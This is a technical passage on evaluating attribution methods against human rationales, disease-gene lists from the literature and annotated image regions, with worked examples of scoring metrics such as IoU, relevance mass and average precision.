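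In e-SNLI, which Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues built in 2018, the annotation rules partly determine the rationale. Annotators see two sentences. If the second follows from the first, they must mark at least one word in the first. If the two contradict each other, they must mark at least one word in each. If the pair is neutral, meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, they may mark words only in the second.

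The pair "A woman is buying flowers" and "A woman is buying flowers for her mother" is neutral, and the natural words to mark are "for her mother". Those three words alone don't show that the pair is neutral, because that depends on the first sentence *not* mentioning a mother. A classifier has to check the first sentence, so an attribution that correctly gives it some importance will score lower against the marked words.

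HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Gab and Twitter, each labeled hate speech, offensive or normal, has a similar problem. Annotators can justify the label "hate speech" by highlighting a slur, but a post is normal because it lacks such language, so they have nothing to highlight.

### Marking enough evidence or all of it

A minimal rationale contains just enough evidence to justify the label, while a complete rationale contains all the evidence. An invented review, with the label "positive", shows how much this matters:

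*The opening drags, but this is a delightful film. The jokes land, the cast is marvellous and I hummed the tunes all the way home.*

Suppose one annotator follows the instruction "mark enough to justify the label" and another "mark all the evidence". Attributions A and B are the highest-scoring words from two explanations.

| Word | Enough to justify | All the evidence | Attribution A | Attribution B |
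|---|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | marked | marked | chosen | |
| land | | marked | | chosen |
| marvellous | | marked | | chosen |
| hummed | | marked | | chosen |

Attribution A matches the minimal rationale exactly but includes only one of the four words in the complete one. Attribution B shares no words with the minimal rationale, although all of its words are in the complete one. Which attribution scores better depends on the instruction given to annotators, and neither score shows which words the classifier used. The minimal rationale is also partly arbitrary, because an annotator could just as well have marked only "marvellous".

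A third kind of instruction asks annotators to mark a word if deleting it would make them less confident in the label. An annotator who took this literally might mark nothing here, because the review would still be clearly positive if only one of the four words were deleted. The example of the two cloudy lung patches has the same problem.

Annotators following any of these instructions would leave "drags" out of the rationale, because it counts against the label. A good attribution should give it a negative score. If an evaluator ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, "drags" may rank highly and count as a mistake.

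The instruction seems to matter about as much in real data. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in some of the movie reviews. In 50 of those reviews, the complete rationales covered 19.1% of the words, compared with 9.35% for the original rationales in the training reviews. The new annotators marked more phrases (about 12 per review instead of 9) and longer ones (12.8 words instead of 7.7). For Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The reviews and annotators also differed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the wording, but those differences alone seem unlikely to double or triple the share.

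The original movie rationales are therefore risky to treat as a complete list of important words. When an attribution gives a high score to an unmarked word, there is a fair chance the annotator would have accepted the word but had already marked enough others. Complete rationales avoid most of this problem, but they take longer to collect.

### Predicting from rationales alone

If a rationale justifies a label, a model should be able to predict that label from the rationale alone. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested this on six datasets, four of which were also in ERASER. The other two were WikiAttack, a set of comments from Wikipedia editors with any personal attacks marked, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short snippets from film reviews. The researchers used an algorithm to derive the SST rationales from people's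 sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so no annotator highlighted them directly.

Carton and colleagues compared three versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The first was trained and tested on full texts, the second was trained on full texts and tested on rationales alone, and the third was trained and tested on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, at least one of the versions tested on rationales was more accurate than the first, even though the first had the most information. Based on accuracy, they judge the human rationales to be strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the movie reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

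The success on movie reviews is partly due to the annotator knowing the label and marking only phrases that supported it. A positive review that mixes praise with complaints is reduced to its praise, so the annotator has already done the hardest part of the classification. The result is a useful check that the marked phrases contain enough information to reach the label, but it doesn't show that a reader of the full review would need only those phrases.

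Something similar may have happened with e-SNLI, where accuracy improved significantly once the model could train on rationales. Neutral pairs have no marked words in the first sentence, so a model could learn that an empty first sentence means "neutral" without understanding either sentence. Carton and colleagues don't test this, but they suggest that the uneven length of the rationales contributes to the unusual result for e-SNLI. The rationales cover nearly 40% of the words when one sentence follows from the other, but only 16% in neutral pairs.

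They also ran removal tests on the human rationales. Deleting the rationale lowered RoBERTa's probability for its prediction by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, so the model often kept much of its confidence. For sufficiency, they turned the usual scale around so that 1 is best:

suff(R) = 1 − max(0, s(x) − s(x with only R kept)).

On this scale, a rationale with no words can look excellent. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" when it received an empty text. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the annotators had marked nothing, and this empty rationale scored 0.971. To correct for this, the researchers measured the improvement over an empty text:

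normalised suff(R) = (suff(R) − suff(∅)) / (1 − suff(∅)).

An empty rationale now scores 0, and the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty one. This affects any evaluation that uses human rationales as a standard for removal tests, because the raw scores partly measure the model's default prediction.

Finally, they deleted random parts of each rationale to see how quickly the scores fell. The rationales in the movie reviews, SST and WikiAttack were so redundant that the remaining words were usually still enough. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the words depended more on each other, and losing a few could make the rest useless. Redundant texts allow many different minimal rationales, as in the invented review, so the choice of instruction probably matters most for the first three datasets.

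### Evidence outside the rationale

A word can help predict the label even if no annotator would mark it. Zaidan and colleagues trained one classifier on only the phrases that an annotator had marked as reasons for the label, and another on the reviews with those phrases deleted. Both did worse than a classifier trained on complete reviews, but the one trained on only the marked phrases did worst, so the unmarked text was more useful for training than the marked text.

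Two things limit what this result shows. The classifier trained on short phrases was tested on complete reviews, a kind of text it had never seen. The guidelines also let the annotator stop early, so the unmarked text still contained ordinary praise and complaints. The complete rationales in ERASER suggest that about half of the evidence people would recognise remained in the unmarked text.

However, even a complete rationale would leave out some evidence. An annotator may mark "funny" in "I kept waiting for it to be funny" but not the words that turn it into a complaint. Annotators may also omit names and other details that seem too obvious to mark. One FEVER example from Carton and colleagues contains the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's rationale left out the album's title, so a model given only the rationale lacked the information to match the date to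 the album, and sufficiency fell to 0.005.

Style is harder to highlight because it is spread across the whole review. Reviewers who disliked a film may write shorter sentences, ask more rhetorical questions or spend longer on the plot. A classifier that counts words can pick up such tendencies from hundreds of reviews, but an annotator who reads one review at a time can't tell that a common word is slightly more frequent in negative ones.

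Individual reviewers' habits can also help predict whether a review is positive or negative. The 2,000 movie reviews came from only 312 people, each of whom could contribute up to 20 positive and 20 negative reviews. If a harsh critic always signs off with the same phrase, that phrase helps predict the rating of the critic's next review, but not of anyone else's. An annotator asked to mark reasons to see the film would never mark the phrase, but an attribution that gives it a high score may well be right about the classifier.

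This may be one reason why Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that reproducing human rationales as accurately as possible is not necessarily the best way to improve a model's predictions.

### Differences between groups of annotators

Most projects that collect rationales treat annotators as interchangeable. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited annotators from six groups, combining two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). After exclusions, 744 annotators remained, and each marked about ten texts. The texts were 480 and 263 sentences from two sentiment datasets and 500 common-sense questions from CoS-E. Six people, one from each group, marked each text.

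These annotators chose the labels themselves, unlike the annotator of the 1,800 movie reviews. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let them do so because they worried that people are bad at explaining other people's decisions, and that a fixed label might suit some groups better than others. They compared rationales only on texts where all the groups had chosen the same label, so that differences in the marks wouldn't just reflect different opinions about the text.

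Even so, they found systematic differences between the groups' rationales. They also compared these rationales with attributions for 16 language models, and the attributions agreed best with annotators who were older, White, or both. The same explanation could therefore get a higher score if the evaluator hired different annotators.

The source of this bias is less clear. The attributions came from two methods that often disagree with each other, so this is again a joint test of model and method. Either the models rely on words that older and White annotators consider important, or the methods tend to highlight such words whether or not the models rely on them. Larger models were slightly more accurate but agreed less with the human rationales. They may rely on evidence that people don't mark, or the attribution methods may work less well on them.

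Only one person per group annotated each text, so a difference on a single text can't be attributed to the groups, and the pattern appears only on average across texts. The groups were also more sharply defined than real populations, because the researchers excluded people whose answers about their ethnicity didn't match the recruitment data. Many of those excluded had been recruited as Latino but described themselves as White.

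Some variation would remain even within a group. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat the choice of rationales as partly random, so the same person with the same reasons might mark different words on another day. If a rationale is a noisy sample of someone's reasons, several people's marks would be more informative than one person's, even if nobody had made a mistake.

### Rationales and large language models

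Human marks are still the usual reference. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing attribution methods, includes three datasets by default, all with human rationales: the movie reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI. The 2026 study *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* also relied on human annotators.

On the movie reviews, Dhaini and colleagues found that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, agreed best with the human rationales, while DeepLIFT, which compares the model's internal activations with those for a baseline input, had the best overall faithfulness scores. Their model, XLM-RoBERTa, is far smaller than current chatbots, but the lack of a link between agreement with human rationales and faithfulness in *ICE* also suggests that the method that agrees best with people may not be the most faithful.

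Rationales written by language models are attractive mainly because they are cheap. For their "expert" rankings, Lu and Ma gave GPT-4 a text and its label and asked it to rank all the words by how much they contributed to the label. On samples of 74 to 86 texts, the rank correlations with their human researcher were 0.71 and 0.77 for film-review snippets, and 0.83 and 0.86 for requests to a voice assistant. These are fairly high, but without a second researcher, they can't be compared with the agreement between two people.

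Ranking every word also makes GPT-4 draw distinctions that hardly mean anything. In "something the true film buff will enjoy", it sensibly ranked "enjoy" first, but it also ranked "something" above "film" and "buff". A person asked to highlight the evidence would leave "something", "film" and "buff" unmarked.

GPT-4's choices also did fairly well on removal tests, although GPT-4 had no information about how the classifier worked. On posts from online newsgroups, the words it chose had a comprehensiveness of 0.585 for one classifier, compared with 0.887 for Shapley values and 0.216 for integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to small changes in the input. This suggests that the classifier often used the obvious words, so a plausible guess would be fairly faithful on this dataset. The result doesn't make GPT-4 a good reference where the classifier uses something less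 obvious.

Model-written references also add a new risk, because language models learn from similar text and the model that writes the reference may share biases and blind spots with the model under test. The two would then agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Human annotators share blind spots too, but they didn't learn them from the same training data.

A language model can also explain itself by naming the words that led to its answer. Such a self-explanation could match human rationales very closely just because the model has read many examples of people justifying their opinions. Dhaini and colleagues avoid asking for self-explanations, fearing they would be unfaithful. Their software uses a language model only to put the scores from the attribution methods into words.

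## Compiling lists of disease genes from the literature

To test explanations of models that use gene measurements, evaluators compile a list of genes that scientists have linked to the disease in published research, then check whether the model's most important genes are on it. They rely on the literature because nobody can highlight the evidence in these measurements as an annotator can in a film review. The data typically give the expression of some 20,000 genes in each tumour, meaning how much RNA the cells make from each gene, and even a specialist can't tell from one tumour's numbers which genes make it an aggressive cancer.

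The same list applies to all patients, so evaluators usually compare it with global attributions, or with local attributions averaged over many samples. Radiologists and crowd workers annotate the same images the model receives, but the scientists behind a gene list often studied data the model never receives, such as mutations in families with many cases of cancer.

### Making a list

An evaluator first decides which disease the list should cover and what kind of evidence counts. Five public databases are common starting points, and they differ in their criteria for including genes.

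| Database | How a gene gets in |
|---|---|
| Cancer Gene Census (part of COSMIC, a catalogue of cancer mutations) | Experts find published evidence that the gene helps cause cancer when it mutates. Tier 1 genes have strong evidence and tier 2 genes have some. |
| OncoKB | Curators record what mutations in the gene do in cancer and whether they affect the choice of treatment. |
| OMIM | Curators summarise papers that connect the gene with an inherited disorder or trait. |
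| DisGeNET | An expert database links the gene to the disease, or a text-mining program finds the link in publications. |
| Open Targets | Genetic studies, existing drugs, text mining or other data link the gene to the disease, and the database combines them into a score. |

DisGeNET and Open Targets cover far more genes than the others because they collect much of their evidence automatically, but the evidence for many of these genes is weak. Both attach scores to their gene-disease links, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. The evaluator should choose it before anyone looks at the attributions, since an evaluator who has seen them can move the cut-off until the agreement looks good.

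The gene names in the list must then match those in the model's inputs. Doctors write HER2 for a gene whose official symbol is ERBB2, and some papers use FAT10 where others use UBD. A simple text comparison would treat these as different genes and count a correct attribution as a miss. The usual remedy is to convert both the list and the inputs to the same stable identifiers and check by hand any names that fail to convert.

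Finally, the evaluator removes genes that aren't inputs to the model, either because the laboratory didn't measure them or because the analyst filtered them out before training to keep the number of inputs manageable. Removing them is fair to the attribution method, which can only score inputs. But the evaluator should report how many genes were removed, because it can be most of the list.

### The breast-cancer example from SAGE

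Covert and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to illustrate SAGE, their method for global attributions. SAGE applies Shapley values to the model-based predictive power defined earlier. If v(S) is the power the model gets from a set of genes S, the score for gene i out of d genes is

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other genes and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. Each score is thus the average amount by which revealing the gene reduces the model's error, and the scores add up to the model's total predictive power.

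The model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that distinguished four subtypes of breast cancer from the expression of 50 genes. The data came from 556 tumours, 334 of which were used for training. BCL11A received the highest score, and an earlier paper had linked it to triple-negative breast cancer, a particularly aggressive form. BRCA1 and BRCA2, probably the best-known breast-cancer genes, also ranked high. The top gene without a known link to breast cancer was SLC25A1, and Covert and colleagues cited a paper linking it to lung cancer.

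The apparent agreement depends heavily on how they chose the 50 genes. According to their supplement, they picked "a small set" of genes with known links to breast cancer by hand and drew the rest at random. The supplement doesn't give the size of the set. They used only 50 genes to avoid overfitting, which is sensible, since a model with 20,000 inputs and 334 training examples can easily learn chance patterns in the sample. But this meant that they used the literature both to help choose the model's input genes and to judge which of those genes the model relied on.

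Suppose ten of the genes were hand-picked and the other 40 were drawn at random from a pool of about 20,000. A gene that matters for the subtypes but that nobody has linked to breast cancer then had about a one in 500 chance of being in the panel. The comparison could show that genes with a known link outrank random ones, but it was very unlikely to reveal a new signal. It was also a fairly easy test, because most random genes presumably have less to do with breast cancer than genes picked for their connection to it.

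The test still provides some evidence, because BCL11A would have been unlikely to come first if SAGE had scrambled the scores. Covert and colleagues also used the interventional version of SAGE, so any gene the model ignored would have scored zero, as BMI did in the earlier example. The high score for BRCA1 therefore suggests that the model used it.

However, the comparison with the literature gives little evidence about whether SAGE is better than other methods, because Covert and colleagues show it only for SAGE. To compare methods, they instead retrained the model on 5,000 random subsets of the genes and checked whether the summed scores of a subset predicted how well the new model did. The correlation was 0.861 for SAGE and 0.872 for a much simpler method, which scores each gene by how well it predicts the subtype on its own. The simpler method might well have put the known genes at the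 top too.

### Genes that matter through mutation

The Cancer Gene Census lists genes whose mutations contribute to cancer. A mutation in KRAS, for instance, can leave the protein permanently switched on without changing how much RNA the cell makes from the gene. A model given only expression data can't detect such a mutation directly, however important KRAS is to the tumour.

In *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022) looked at 11 well-known cancer-promoting genes in 11 types of tumour. Seven of the genes, including KRAS, showed no significant difference in expression from normal tissue in any of the tumour types.

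They then trained a neural network to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using the expression of 19,657 genes in 13,461 samples from 18 tumour types and 19 normal tissue types. It classified 98.6% of test samples correctly and did almost as well on a separate set of lung samples. To find out which genes it relied on, they used a version of integrated gradients that compares each tumour with the median normal sample.

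Most of the known cancer genes from COSMIC had lower scores than the top genes, and many scored close to zero. Cancer genes were slightly more common among the genes with strongly negative scores than expected by chance. The signs also made sense, since genes that promote cancer tended to have positive scores and genes that suppress it tended to have negative ones. But the 1,768 genes the network relied on most were largely different from those on the COSMIC list. Fewer than 2% of them carried a mutation known to drive cancer in any tumour from the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection. Many of the genes with high positive scores help cells process RNA.

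An evaluator who treated COSMIC as the ground truth would have to rate this explanation poorly. Jha and colleagues instead conclude that the network found a signature of cancer that had not been found in mutation studies. They think the changes in expression could be causes of cancer, consequences of it or a mixture. A list of causes will leave out the consequences, even though they can be just as useful for telling a tumour from normal tissue.

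Their conclusion is plausible, but the low overlap with COSMIC doesn't establish it. The two largest sources of samples were TCGA and a collection of normal tissue, so the network could partly have learned to recognise which project a sample came from, and that would also produce a low overlap. Jha and colleagues added 12 smaller datasets and corrected for differences between the sources to reduce this risk.

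A gene can be useful to a model for a different reason than the one that put it on a list. BRCA1 and BRCA2 are famous because inherited mutations in them raise the risk of breast cancer. The model in the SAGE example was given no mutation data, so it must have used differences in the genes' expression between subtypes. Their high rank is welcome, but it doesn't follow from the research on inherited mutations.

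### Recovering the targets of drugs

Studies of drug response seem to have a more precise reference. Most cancer drugs act on particular proteins, and drug databases list the genes for those proteins as the drug's putative targets. If a model predicts which cells a drug will kill, a good explanation should presumably rank these genes highly.

Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction*, scored attributions this way. For each drug, a model used gene expression to sort cancer cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes) into sensitive, intermediate and resistant. The researchers ranked the genes by importance and measured how close the targets came to the top:

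NDCG@k = [Σ_{j=1..k} rel_j / log₂(j + 1)] / [Σ_{j=1..min(k,ρ)} 1 / log₂(j + 1)].

Here rel_j is 1 if the gene in position j is a target and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the number of targets. The denominator is the best possible score, so a perfect ranking gets 1. For a drug with one target, the score is 1 if the target comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, 0.25 if it comes fifteenth and 0 if it isn't in the top k. Unlike a hit rate, this score gives partial credit for a target that is in the top k but ranks lower than it should.

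ILLUME+, the method the paper proposes, ranked the targets higher than SHAP and LIME did. It learns a simplified version of the model around each cell line and takes the gene scores from that version.

The choice of drugs limits what this result shows. Of the 286 drugs in the response data, 151 had targets among the measured genes. Before training, the Boruta algorithm compared each gene with shuffled copies of the genes and removed genes that didn't help predict the response. Ciaperoni and colleagues then kept only the drugs whose targets had all survived this step, which left 20 of the 151.

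This is reasonable for comparing attribution methods, since no method could have found a target that the model never received. But for the other 131 drugs, Boruta had removed at least one target, even though the researchers had set it to keep genes in doubtful cases. Drugs with several targets were more likely to lose one, so this count overstates how often a single target is uninformative. Still, it suggests that a target's expression is often a poor predictor of whether the drug will work. A drug may need its target to be present in the cell but work no better when there is more of it, or the response may depend on a mutation in the target or on some other gene.

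The 20 remaining drugs are therefore those for which the reference was most likely to fit the model. If we read the scores as evidence that drug-response models rediscover drug targets, we overlook the 131 drugs for which the results were already unfavorable.

Even for some of the 20, it isn't clear that the model learned much. Its scores on held-out cell lines ranged from 0.347 to 0.581, on a measure where guessing among three equally common classes gets about 0.33. There is little reason to think the model learned how the lowest-scoring drug works, so a low rank for that drug's target might not indicate a problem with the attribution method.

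### A list for the disease and a list for the prediction

A breast-cancer model might separate tumours from healthy tissue, distinguish subtypes or estimate how long a patient will live. Suppose that every breast tumour makes three times as much RNA from some gene as healthy tissue does. That gene would be excellent for detecting tumours but wouldn't help distinguish subtypes. It would belong on any list of breast-cancer genes, but a faithful explanation of a subtype classifier would give it a score near zero.

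MDM2, for example, was among the seven cancer genes in the data from Jha and colleagues whose expression didn't differ between tumours and normal tissue. But it is a known predictor of the response to Nutlin-3, a drug that blocks the MDM2 protein. Whether MDM2 belongs in the reference set therefore depends on whether the model is distinguishing tumours from normal tissue or predicting drug response, even though both predictions are about cancer.

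For disease subtypes, the test that defines them sometimes provides a much better gene list than the general literature. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict the subtypes of 1,083 breast tumours from the expression of 5,000 genes. The subtypes came from PAM50, a standard test based on the expression of 50 genes. These 50 genes determine the label by definition, so any that were among the model's inputs would make an unusually suitable reference set.

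Agarwal and colleagues supported their top ten genes with papers on breast cancer. The ten included ESR1, FOXA1 and MLPH, which are all PAM50 genes. RRM2 and SFRP1 made the top 25 with their method, MDI+, but not with any competing method. Agarwal and colleagues cited a paper for each, one on the growth of breast-cancer cells and one on tumour stage and prognosis. Both genes are also part of PAM50, which is a more direct reason to expect them in the ranking.

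Even the PAM50 genes wouldn't be a complete list of what the model could legitimately use. The expression levels of different genes often rise and fall together, so a gene outside the 50 can stand in for one of them. GATA3 also ranked near the top, and its absence from PAM50 doesn't make that a mistake.

### Well-studied genes

Scientists study some genes far more than others. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, an older study of genes active in the brain, noted that more than a third of all protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function. Since lists of disease genes come from the literature, these genes are unlikely to appear on them.

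Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties largely explains how much attention a gene gets. Together with what was known about related genes in laboratory animals, these properties accurately predicted the number of publications on a gene, the year of the first one and the funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The amount of research on a gene is therefore a poor guide to its importance in disease, and a lack of research doesn't mean that scientists tested the gene and found nothing.

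This neglect persists even with experiments that measure all genes at once, which don't depend on anyone's choice of gene. Earlier studies had shown that such experiments often do flag understudied genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that scientists shift their attention to well-known genes when they summarise and write up the results, and that later studies don't bring the others back. A database that relies on what papers discuss will therefore favour well-known genes too.

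The pattern also appeared with COVID-19, a new disease that should have had less old literature to follow. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that genes linked to the disease by genome-wide data remained ignored unless scientists had already studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. The study was early and cautions that the importance of individual genes was not yet known. Still, it shows that a gene list for a new disease can partly reflect which genes were already popular.

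A model trained on all genes has no access to publication counts, so it may rely on an obscure gene and score lower as a result. The bias might also raise the model's score. If some of the properties that attract scientists to a gene also make it easier to measure accurately, a model will tend to rely on well-studied genes because their data are cleaner, and its agreement with the list will be higher than the biology alone justifies. None of these studies tested this with attributions, but an evaluator could partly correct for it by comparing the listed genes with unlisted genes that have a similar number of publications.

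### Looking for a paper after seeing the ranking

Many studies have no fixed list. The researchers rank the genes, look up the top ones and cite papers that connect them with the disease. This takes little effort and lets them use findings too recent or too specific for a database. But they are also very likely to find support for their ranking, because a cancer researcher can find some connection to cancer for most genes. João Pedro de Magalhães made this point in a 2022 article titled *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer*.

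Suppose that 80% of genes have at least one paper linking them to some kind of cancer. If an attribution method picked its top ten genes at random, a literature search would find support for eight of them on average. It would find support for at least eight in about two-thirds of random rankings, and for all ten in roughly one in nine. Citations for each of the top genes are therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good.

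Supporting papers are even easier to find when links to related diseases count. SLC25A1 had no known link to breast cancer, so Covert and colleagues cited its link to lung cancer. They don't claim that this proves a role in breast cancer, but it is likely to reassure the reader. Similarly, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, supported two top genes in a model of Alzheimer's disease with papers on prion diseases and frontotemporal dementia. These diseases also damage the brain, so the connection isn't absurd. But a rule that accepts related diseases accepts many more genes, and in both studies the researchers could choose the rule after seeing which genes lacked a direct link. Chen and colleagues' example for breast-cancer stage is better, because the paper they cited on UBE2C had found that the gene's activity rises with the size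 and grade of the tumour.

Sometimes no result of a literature search could have counted against the explanation. For the lung-cancer drug erlotinib, Ciaperoni and colleagues present a rule from ILLUME+ that predicts resistance from the expression of six genes. One gene, PSEN2, fits a known mechanism of resistance. For EVL, the supporting papers concern colorectal cancer and the spread of breast cancer, not erlotinib. IRF6 and IL13RA1 have different roles in different tumours, which the researchers describe as more nuanced. The genes with little cancer research behind them "could be potential biomarkers". The method therefore gets credit for a gene even when there is no literature to support it. Ciaperoni and colleagues say that such findings need independent experiments. The findings are reasonable suggestions for experiments, but they aren't evidence that the explanation is right.

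Agarwal and colleagues also checked MDI+ against a list that existed before their ranking. In 2012, the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia project had published genes whose expression predicted the response to particular drugs. They trained models for 24 drugs on expression data from 472 of the project's cell lines. MDI+ ranked every gene from the earlier list in the top five for its drug except MDM2, which ranked 17th for Nutlin-3.

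They could report this miss only because they had a fixed list. A search that starts from the top-ranked genes never reaches the 17th, so it can't find an important gene that the method has ranked too low. The list also let them compare methods. The four others ranked MDM2 22nd, 30th, 35th and 53rd, which favours MDI+, but one gene is not enough evidence for choosing a method.

This list also avoids several of the problems with general disease lists, because it covers expression rather than mutation and names predictors for a particular drug. But it came from the same project as the new data. If a quirk of those cell lines made a gene look predictive in 2012, it could do so again in 2025, and the two analyses would agree even if both were wrong about cancer in patients. A list from other cell lines or from patients would be a stronger test.

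Where no suitable list exists, a literature search can still be informative if researchers decide beforehand what counts as support. They might require the same disease, the same kind of measurement and an effect in the same direction. They could then mix the top genes with genes that scored near zero, and have someone who doesn't know which is which do the search. Jha and colleagues compared their high-scoring genes with an equal number of near-zero genes and showed that the high-scoring ones were more strongly conserved in evolution. They also named nine high-scoring genes outside COSMIC that, according to the literature, can promote the growth or transformation of cells, but they didn't run the same search on the comparison group. If nine such genes are just as easy to find in that group, finding them among the high-scoring genes is not evidence that the attributions are correct.

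## Scoring agreement and setting the chance baseline

An attribution gives each feature a number, while a reference set only divides the features into important and unimportant ones. Any score that compares the two has to discard some information, and what it discards depends on the score. A score also means little until we know what an uninformative explanation would get.

### Scoring a heatmap

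Suppose an image consists of 100 cells and a radiologist has outlined a block of eight, two rows by four. That is 8% of the image, close to the 8.2% that Qiu gives for the boxes in ChestX-ray14. An invented heatmap scores the cells like this:

| Part of the image | Cells | Score per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the outline, the peak | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Inside the outline, next to the peak | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
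| Inside the outline, the rest | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A separate 3 × 3 patch outside | 9 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Faint background | 68 | 0.2 | 13.6 |
| Everything else | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The hit rate looks only at the highest-scoring point in each image:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses).

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a heatmap as a hit if its highest-scoring point falls on the object, even if a patch outside the object scores almost as high. It also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, because some of the heatmaps were only seven pixels across. This margin makes small objects much easier to hit, since it expands a target of 20 by 20 pixels to 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

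Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure in CheXlocalize, needs a region and not just a point. The evaluator picks a threshold and keeps the set E of cells that score at least that much. If G is the reference region and the bars count cells,

IoU = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|.

At a threshold of 0.5, the heatmap's region E has 15 cells, six of which lie in the eight-cell annotation G, so the IoU is 6/17, or 0.35. IoU ignores differences between the scores above the threshold. It also rewards a heatmap for covering the whole annotation. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that a classifier may need only part of an object, in which case a correct heatmap scores lower. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* therefore also reports the share of the annotation that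 the heatmap covers (here 6/8) and the share of the heatmap's region that lies inside the annotation (6/15). These shares show whether a low IoU comes from the heatmap missing parts of the annotation or extending beyond it.

Many evaluations simplify further and count an image as correct if the IoU reaches 0.5. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that an IoU of 1% and one of 49.9% then both count as zero. In its example from a dataset of bird photographs, a method with 98.45% of its boxes correct had an average IoU of only 73.12%.

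The share of attribution inside the region, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, needs no threshold:

share inside = Σ_{j in G} e_j / Σ_j e_j,

where e_j is the score of cell j. Here it is 6/25, or 24%. Large regions naturally contain more attribution, so it helps to divide by the region's share of the image:

enrichment = share inside / (|G| / number of cells) = 0.24 / 0.08 = 3.

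An average cell inside the outline thus has three times the attribution of an average cell in the whole image, although 76% of the attribution lies outside it. Enrichment can reach at most 12.5 for this region but only 2 for a region that fills half the image, so average enrichment is hard to interpret when regions differ greatly in size.

Faint background scores have a large effect on the share inside. Setting every score below 0.3 to zero for a cleaner picture would raise the share to 51% and the enrichment to 6.4. Negative scores also cause problems because they can bring the denominator close to zero. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used only positive scores and divided the average outside the box by the average inside, which gives 0.28 for this heatmap. It interpreted a high ratio as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, whereas a test of the explanation would count the same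 ratio against the explanation.

The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, define it from

precision(τ) = |E ∩ G| / |E| and recall(τ) = |E ∩ G| / |G|,

where E now depends on the threshold τ. As τ falls, they add up the precision at each step times the increase in recall:

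average precision = Σ_l precision(τ_l) × [recall(τ_l) − recall(τ_{l−1})].

The example scores 0.77, compared with about 0.08 for a random ordering of the cells. Its score is high because only the order of the cells matters, so the faint background lowers it only slightly. Choe and colleagues also pool the pixels of all images, which gives large objects more weight.

### Choosing a threshold and drawing a box

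If the reference is a box, the evaluator usually turns the heatmap into a box as well. One common rule draws it around the largest connected patch above the threshold. Others use the patch that contains the peak, or everything above the threshold. Suppose the patch outside the outline lies diagonally below the peak, so that a box around both covers 56 cells, and the faint background reaches every edge of the image. The IoU of the heatmap is then

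| Threshold | No box | Largest patch | Patch with the peak | Everything above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same heatmap can score anywhere from 0 to 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the largest patch is the one outside the outline, so the rule discards the correct peak.

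Covert and Lee warn that the method of generating boxes can significantly affect the results. One simple rule they give as an example draws the smallest box around the highest-scoring half of the pixels. This box covers at least half the image, so its IoU with a region covering 8% of the image can't exceed 0.16. They also describe a better approach by Simonyan and colleagues, who used the highest and lowest scores to infer the colours of the object and the background, then separated the two by colour. This gave strong results even with a very basic attribution method, but those results were partly due to the colour separation.

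A fixed threshold can also make newer methods look better than they are. Choe and colleagues retested five methods for locating objects with models trained only on image labels, comparing them with the older class activation mapping (CAM). CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, projects the classifier's weights onto its last layer of image features. On ImageNet, the published score for getting both the label and the box right had risen from 43.6% to 48.7%. But when Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold and the same annotated images for tuning, the best of the five was only 0.2 percentage points better than CAM on average over three datasets. Some newer methods spread the heatmap over more of the object, which can improve the boxes at a fixed threshold without improving them at the best one.

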